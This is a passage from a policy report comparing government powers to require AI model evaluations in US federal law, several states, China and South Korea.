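The Commerce Department can also influence developers through export control law, which allows it to require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but in May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

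In June 2026 the government reportedly used export controls on Anthropic's models. Such controls would constrain a company with customers around the world, and officials could use them to bargain for tests. They would still differ from an assessment mandate, because a licence requirement applies to transfers of technology. A developer that kept its model in the United States, with no foreign staff or customers, could avoid the requirement without undergoing any evaluation.

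### Powers over particular sectors

Federal agencies have much stronger powers where AI is part of an activity they already regulate. These powers depend on what a product is for or who uses it, much as the EU's high-risk list does, but the United States has no federal equivalent of that list. For example, no federal agency has to assess a program that ranks job applicants before a supermarket chain uses it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can investigate a charge of discrimination and subpoena records, but by then the program may have rejected thousands of people.

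**Medical devices.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence about an AI medical device before allowing it to be sold. For example, the manufacturer of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans would usually have to notify the FDA before sale and show that the software is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The manufacturer might run the software on scans that specialists have already read, then report how many strokes it missed and how often it raised a false alarm. If the evidence is inadequate, the FDA can ask for more and pause its review until the manufacturer responds. The manufacturer generally has up to 180 days to do so.

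Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve planned changes to an AI device in advance, so that they don't need a new submission for each update. Once devices are on sale, the agency can order further studies of certain ones whose failure could cause serious harm. These powers depend on the product's intended medical use. They normally don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to ask about their symptoms. They also don't cover some software that helps doctors make decisions, provided the doctors can check the basis of its advice.

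**Banking.** Bank supervisors usually examine banks every 12 to 18 months and can ask to see any model a bank uses. If a bank uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan, for example, an examiner can ask for the model's documentation and its validation, a check by people who did not build it. Supervisors have recommended such checks in their guidance since 2011. The guidance is not binding, but an examiner who considers poor validation a danger to the bank can require its board to correct the problem. If the bank fails to do so, the supervisor can begin proceedings for a binding order. Supervisors may also examine services that an outside company performs for the bank, so a bank cannot avoid examination of its model by outsourcing it.

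**Consumer protection.** Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of an offence. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, asking how they tested and monitored the effects of AI companions on children. Like the EU's requests for information, the orders did not require the companies to run new tests.

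The FTC can use a settlement to require a company to test its AI systems. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the chain from using the technology for security for five years. It also required Rite Aid to assess similar biometric systems before using them and every year afterwards. Violations can bring civil penalties, but the settlement binds only Rite Aid and came after customers had been harmed. The FTC can also withdraw its orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service, as part of the administration's review of burdens on AI.

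### Rules for the government's own AI

The federal government's broadest assessment rules apply to its own agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health or access to employment. A federal agency that used the ranking tool to choose whom to interview would probably have to follow the memorandum, but the supermarket chain would not.

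A federal agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it and write an impact assessment that includes the system's purpose, expected benefits, data and risks. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system in use and stop using it if it cannot meet the minimum requirements. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. The rules do not cover national security systems, and small, time-limited pilot projects can qualify for an exemption.

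An agency can also waive individual requirements. Its chief AI officer must first assess the risks of the particular system and find in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary, but it doesn't need OMB's prior approval, so the agency that wants to use the system also decides whether to waive the requirement. Publication is a useful check, but a short summary may not give outsiders enough detail to dispute the decision.

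The government can pass some of these duties on to its suppliers. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to include contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate the AI they buy. A vendor may refuse those terms and lose the contract. For a company that wants federal business, this can be a stronger incentive than a voluntary accord. However, the contract terms give agencies no rights over models they do not buy.

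### Bills that would create a general power

Bills in Congress differ on whether the government should test models itself or supervise private evaluators. The main bill for government testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026, the government would supervise private evaluators.

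| Proposal | Who holds the power | Trigger | Timing | Main sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department, which would run a testing programme | Training above 10^26 operations | Before deployment, with no fixed interval afterwards | No deployment without compliance; at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), compliance audit | Commerce Department sets the rules; the developer hires the auditor | Training above 10^26 operations, plus more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Every year | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026; not enacted |
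| FRONTIER Act, independent verification | Commerce Department licenses evaluators and can order extra assessments | Training above 10^26 operations, plus more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | At least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day | As above |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Commerce secretary | Not public | Not public | Power to block unsafe models | Talks stalled by late September 2026 |

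Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers would have to take part in the Energy Department's programme and hand over information on request, including code, training data and model weights. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department has secure laboratories and staff with security clearances because it has run classified research for decades, particularly on nuclear weapons. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

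*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward that draft in June, and it would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act still restricts what states may require of developers, but it has detailed rules on outside assessment.

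#### Audits and licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which are written plans for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Every large developer would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had done so. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on the result.

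A developer that promised little could pass this audit easily. The largest developers would therefore also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private evaluator with a government licence. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the developer's staff use. It would have access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs.

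Suppose an IVO found that a developer's monitoring would not detect a model attacking outside computers. The IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have to explain within 14 days how it would respond to the recommended fixes. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response, and the under secretary would receive a summary with the opinion within 30 days of the original report. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report.

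The under secretary could order an additional assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check that a developer had made the fixes or follow up on a serious incident. This comes closest to a general federal power to order evaluations, but it applies only to the largest developers, and a private organisation would still carry out the assessment. Commerce could demand the full report and supporting materials, but the bill gives it no express right to run the model.

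The main incentive for IVOs to be honest is the risk of losing their licence. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

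#### Gaps and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer rejects the IVO's recommendations. It fines developers that refuse access or fail to respond, but does not itself require them to make every recommended fix. The department's regulations could specify when corrective action is compulsory. The standard developers must meet is also vague. It depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

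The thresholds are another weakness. They require high revenue as well as high spending, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned almost nothing would escape both the annual audit and the IVO. It would still have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to models trained with less computation.

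In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

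This power explicitly covers models still in the laboratory, whereas it is disputed whether the EU's AI Act does. But the bill would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### The Senate negotiations of autumn 2026

In early September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was drafting a bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered it the only viable option before 2027. The negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would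 let Washington block unsafe models* that they also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models.

A power to request proof would not guarantee an evaluation, because a developer might submit only its own risk assessment. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations asked the Senate to go further, calling for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government.

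By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The independent senator Bernie Sanders had also proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

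The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these proposals that it has not enacted by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

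## What have American states required?

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report what they find. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, and none of the three lets state officials test models themselves. Massachusetts would go further and require independent evaluations if its legislature agrees on a bill by 5 January 2027.

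States have also legislated on ordinary software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California requires risk assessments for some of this software. Colorado enacted a broader requirement in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect.

### The three frontier-model laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) replaced a more ambitious bill. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, and then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53, which followed the group's report, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. One draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois then copied much of its text.

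All three laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers, such as a well-funded start-up with few customers, must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but they do not need a safety framework. A developer's home state makes little difference. New York's law, for example, covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

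Large developers must assess catastrophic risk. The laws define this almost exactly as the federal FRONTIER Act would, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. Information from a model does not count if people can find much the same information elsewhere.

The developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it responds if one is. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. None of the laws lists particular tests or sets a maximum acceptable risk, so the developer chooses both. New York requires slightly more than the other states, because the developer's framework must describe these matters "in detail".

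When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. This second requirement covers models not yet available to customers, which may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

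| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for some reports, also the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
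| Who may make further rules | The legislature; the Office of Emergency Services may only accept federal incident rules as a substitute | The new office | The legislature; the agency may only accept federal rules as a substitute |
| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
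| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The attorney general can seek these penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework, so promises that were once voluntary become enforceable. But this gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing whether every model can help with bioweapons can be fined for skipping a test, but it would have much more discretion over when to test if it had only committed to testing "where appropriate".

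*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. Verification is the weaker part. Officials can read the reports, hear from whistleblowers and sue over false statements, but SB 53 gives them no right to run the model and does not require anyone outside the company to examine the evidence. The paper concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

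### What New York left out

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require an outside audit, though accounts of the law disagree on this. The confusion probably comes from the law's history. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts included a third-party audit, which the final law omits. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

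The amendment entirely replaced the first version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Under the amended Act, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and its report on each new model must disclose how far third parties were involved. A developer that hired nobody could satisfy the second duty by disclosing that fact. The list of violations that can lead to a penalty does not mention audits.

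New York has the strongest rule-making power of the three states. The new office may adopt any regulations needed to implement the law, and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could probably require developers to hand over their frameworks or publish more about an incident. Requiring developers to hire an auditor would be harder to justify, because that goes beyond reporting information they already have. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law's definitions.

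New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because the developer does not have to show that its model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

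### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act's main addition to the California and New York model is a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

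In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety, but the state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice. Auditors that want to be hired again next year therefore still have some reason to be lenient.

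Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to have a safety committee approve the results before release. The auditor could compare the test records with the release date, read the committee's minutes and ask whether the committee really had the authority to delay a release. The law requires a detailed assessment of such internal controls and of the senior staff responsible for them.

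As with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. As a partial safeguard, the same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could therefore report a developer that publicly called a model safe while its own records suggested otherwise.

Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The act does not expressly mention access to the model. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid them to keep copies and restrict their notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they could make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later.

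The auditor's report must describe any material deviation, the developer's explanation for it and recommended improvements to compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain each redaction.

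Officials have no clear right to see more than the public does. They can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the same redactions as in the public version. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some. The attorney general might obtain one during an investigation or lawsuit.

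Under the Illinois act, a company that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that violates its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A bad audit does not automatically lead to a fine, and the act gives nobody the power to stop a release. Developers may eventually be able to comply with a federal law instead, but only if the state agency finds that the federal audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

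According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from then on large developers must summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. Illinois does not require a framework until 2028, but this gap should matter little because large developers that operate in California already need one.

### The Massachusetts proposal

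Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's *Amendment S.3228* (2026), an economic development bill, would have outsiders judge the danger of the models as well as the developer's compliance. Senators approved the bill on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

The bill would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and publish the findings, but the state could not use those findings to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Amendment 471, which Senator Rush offered the day before the vote, sets out such a scheme in detail. Ryan's description of the bill that passed matches the amendment on the main points, though the final wording may differ.

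The amendment, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a large developer to first publish its own risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the developer's released models and any internal models that are materially more capable. It would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

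An outside evaluator would then assess each type of catastrophic risk independently, considering what the models can do and how well the developer's safeguards work. The evaluator would also examine whether the models can automate AI research, which could make other risks grow faster or become harder to monitor. Finally, it would review the developer's risk report, say whether the redactions were appropriate and identify any claims it disagreed with.

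For this work, the evaluator would get unredacted documents, reasonable answers to its questions and access to the developer's most capable frontier models. The amendment does not prescribe particular tests or require the evaluator to run the models, so an evaluator could conceivably base its assessment mainly on the company's own test results. But it would be able to check those results, which an Illinois auditor may not be able to do, and it would have to publish its methods.

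The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the public version of the report within 30 days of delivering the full version. The same yearly compliance audit as in Illinois would continue alongside these evaluations.

The amendment also has stricter rules on independence. Evaluators could not depend on the developer for finances, operations or management, and would have to disclose their funding and recent work for the company to the attorney general. Developers could still pay them at market rates if no other funding existed. The attorney general would publish qualification standards and explore licensing and pooled funding, and could rate evaluators on the quality of their work. The attorney general would have a year to produce this plan, but evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, so the first evaluators could begin work before the qualification standards were set.

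#### Why Anthropic and OpenAI disagree

Anthropic supports the proposal and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Ryan reports that the company wants states to adopt stricter rules as long as there is no federal standard. CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a brief report on a Chinese financial news site, adds that Anthropic thinks the industry should not assess its own safety and needs independent review.

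OpenAI objects that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the attacks legislators fear. It also wants states to follow a single standard based on the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He says the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

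The comparison fairly describes the difference in depth, but it doesn't show that the deeper check is unnecessary, since an inspector can't judge an engine by checking the brake lights. The argument about delay is also weaker than it first appears, because amendment 471 doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation. A developer could release a cybersecurity model the day after one evaluation ended and have it examined in the next. Evaluations could still cause delays indirectly, because they would take up the time of the company's safety staff, and a cautious company might prefer to hold a model until the evaluator had examined it.

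OpenAI's argument for uniformity is stronger. If several states required different evaluations on different schedules, developers would spend money on overlapping tests that might find little new. But a uniform rule could follow Massachusetts just as well as Illinois, so the argument supports a common standard without showing which one is best.

Google is among the companies that have sided with OpenAI against Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed even a yearly compliance audit in a related Massachusetts bill, citing practical problems with implementation. They therefore oppose more than OpenAI does, since OpenAI accepts the Illinois audit as a model.

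#### Status in the conference committee

On 8 July, the House voted 148 to 2 for its own version of the economic development bill, which has no provisions on frontier models. A conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the senators.

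On 3 December the bill was still in negotiation. The House's chief budget negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while the Senate's Michael Rodrigues was optimistic. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass a common text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. The negotiators may remove the AI section to get the rest through, and Governor Maura Healey, who left such rules out of the original proposal, would still have to sign the bill.

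### California's rules on automated decisions

Unlike the frontier-model laws, some state and local laws cover simple programs that rank job applicants. For example, New York City has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools since 2023. California covered such tools through privacy law, and a specialised agency wrote most of the rules.

In November 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and instructed it to require risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal information presents a significant risk to privacy or security. Businesses were to submit the assessments to the agency regularly and weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers, with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing if the risks were greater. The agency had to decide which activities were risky enough to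 require an assessment, what an assessment should contain and how much of it to collect. The proposition separately instructed the agency to regulate automated decision-making.

The agency began formal rule-making in November 2024 with a broad proposal. Business groups and several legislators objected that the agency was exceeding its role and regulating AI in general, and in April 2025 Governor Newsom also urged restraint. The agency published a narrower version in May and adopted the final rules in July. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

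The most important change narrowed the rules to automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The first proposal also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for example by producing a score that a manager relies on heavily. Under the final rules, clicking "approve" does not count as human involvement unless the reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

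A supermarket chain in California could therefore use the ranking tool without being subject to this part of the rules if its recruiters genuinely reviewed the applications. In the EU, the same tool is high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice. This is a serious gap in California's risk assessment rule, because a biased score can influence even a careful recruiter, particularly if applicants near the bottom of the list get less attention.

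The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and access to essential goods from the list of significant decisions. The final list covers finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The agency removed behavioural advertising and the profiling of people in public places from the rules on automated decisions. It also dropped a proposal to require assessments for training certain generative AI models.

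A business that makes no fully automated decisions may still need an assessment. It needs one before it sells personal information or shares it for targeted advertising, and before it processes most kinds of sensitive information. It also needs one before it infers an applicant's or employee's abilities or behaviour through systematic observation, such as keystroke logging or video analysis, or uses personal information to train a tool for significant decisions. So the vendor that trains the ranking tool on past applicants' data might need an assessment even if an employer that uses it does not. These duties apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law, mainly those with annual revenue above roughly $27 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. The law does not cover public agencies or most non-profit organisations.

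#### What a business must assess and submit

The business must record why it wants to process the information, what information it will use, how the technology works, and the expected benefits, possible harms and safeguards. It must also record whether it will go ahead and who approved the decision. It can meet these requirements without testing whether the tool treats men and women differently.

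The original proposal would have prohibited processing whenever the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. In the final rules, restricting or prohibiting such processing is only the "goal" of the assessment. The business itself weighs the risks against the benefits. It could not easily ignore a finding that the risks were greater, but it now has more freedom in how it responds.

The agency also dropped its plan to collect a shortened version of each assessment. Businesses will instead submit the number of assessments they completed or updated, the types of activity and personal information involved, and a signed declaration from a senior executive. The agency or the attorney general can demand a full assessment, which the business must supply within 30 days. For most companies, the agency will therefore know that an assessment exists but not what it concluded, unless a complaint or another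 warning gives it a reason to ask.

The dates depend on when the activity began:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Activity begun before 1 January 2026 and still continuing | Assessment by 31 December 2027 |
| New activity | Assessment before it begins |
| Assessments completed in 2026 and 2027 | Summary information and declaration to the agency by 1 April 2028 |
| Assessments completed in later years | Summary information and declaration by 1 April of the following year |
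| Material change to an activity | Updated assessment within 45 days |
| No material change | Review at least every three years |

Businesses do not have to make routine submissions before April 2028, more than seven years after the vote on Proposition 24. Both the agency and the attorney general can enforce the rules.

### Colorado's repealed impact assessments

Colorado tried to write a fuller system into the statute itself with Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024. The act covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services and essential government services. Because "substantial factor" includes advice to a human, the act would have covered the ranking tool even if an attentive recruiter was using it.

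Most deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance metrics, any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt under certain conditions. Deployers did not have to submit their assessments routinely, but the attorney general could demand them. The attorney general could also make further rules and enforce the act.

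Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations about its effect on technology companies, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Employers and developers complained about the cost and about vague duties to prevent discrimination. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced the act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

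The new law drops the impact assessments, so no Colorado deployer ever had to complete one under the 2024 act. Developers must give deployers information about a tool's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the tool, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and obtain human review. An applicant rejected by the supermarket chain could find out what part the ranking tool played and ask a person to review the decision. But neither the chain nor the vendor would have to check beforehand whether the tool ranks women or disabled applicants lower.

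## What can authorities in other countries require?

Chinese officials can block a chatbot's public release until it passes a security assessment. Few other governments outside the EU have comparable power over general-purpose AI. South Korea requires developers of the largest systems to assess the risks themselves, Britain tests models with the developers' permission, and Canada's compulsory questionnaire applies only to federal bodies. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make independent evaluation compulsory, but it has not yet passed the law.

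### China: security assessment before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

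The provider first tests the service itself or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the file and question the model themselves, then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing for a final decision. The CAC's public list of registered services had 302 entries at the end of 2024. A company that builds its service on another company's registered model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

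Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set out what the assessment should contain. It is formally voluntary, but officials use it to judge applications. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Under the standard, the provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse.

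| What the evaluator checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
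| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would easily pass the second-to-last mark but fail the last one, which allows only 15 refusals in 300 questions.

The 90% mark is less strict than it looks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Some risks need only 20 questions each in the bank of 2,000, so about ten on each would appear in a random sample of 1,000. Because the mark applies to the sample as a whole, a model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. The provider also writes the questions, although officials can ask their own.

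The list of risks mostly concerns the content a model generates, so a high score is little evidence of whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or evade human control. The Interim Measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so they wouldn't cover a program that a supermarket chain uses to rank its job applicants, or a frontier model that only its developer's staff use.

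Within this scope, the CAC decides whether to approve a service before the public gets access, whereas most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own products. Officials can also inspect a service after launch, require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and order the provider to suspend it.

### South Korea: duties on developers

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), the same as in the American state laws. These companies must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users in South Korea, and the larger foreign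 companies must appoint a local representative to submit their results.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for technology policy, holds most of the powers:

- **Receiving results.** Companies covered by Article 32 send the ministry the results of their risk work, and the minister specifies how they must do that work. A draft notice described by Baker Botts, another law firm, would require a first report within three months of the ministry confirming that a system is covered, then one every year. Companies would have one month to report material changes or new risks and seven days to report serious incidents.
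- **Classifying systems.** A company can ask the ministry whether its product is "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of high-risk, and the ministry answers within 30 days.
- **Investigating and giving orders.** The ministry can inspect companies and order them to stop or correct a violation, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains.

Other authorities keep their own powers. For example, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approves AI medical devices, and the Personal Information Protection Commission enforces people's rights over fully automated decisions.

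South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists hiring and loan decisions among high-impact uses of AI, according to the English translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But Article 35 only requires companies to "endeavor" to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights beforehand, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. The main incentive is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

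The government also interprets "high-impact" narrowly. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors and reports that officials said no domestic service qualified when the act took effect. On that reading, the ranking tool would not qualify as long as a recruiter made the final choice, even though hiring is on the list.

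Penalties are small. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company that breaks the rules for high-impact AI is fined only if it ignores a corrective order, and the maximum is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The same applies to breaches of Article 32. Digital Today reported in January that the ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Such a fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the ministry's main leverage is its power to order a company to stop.

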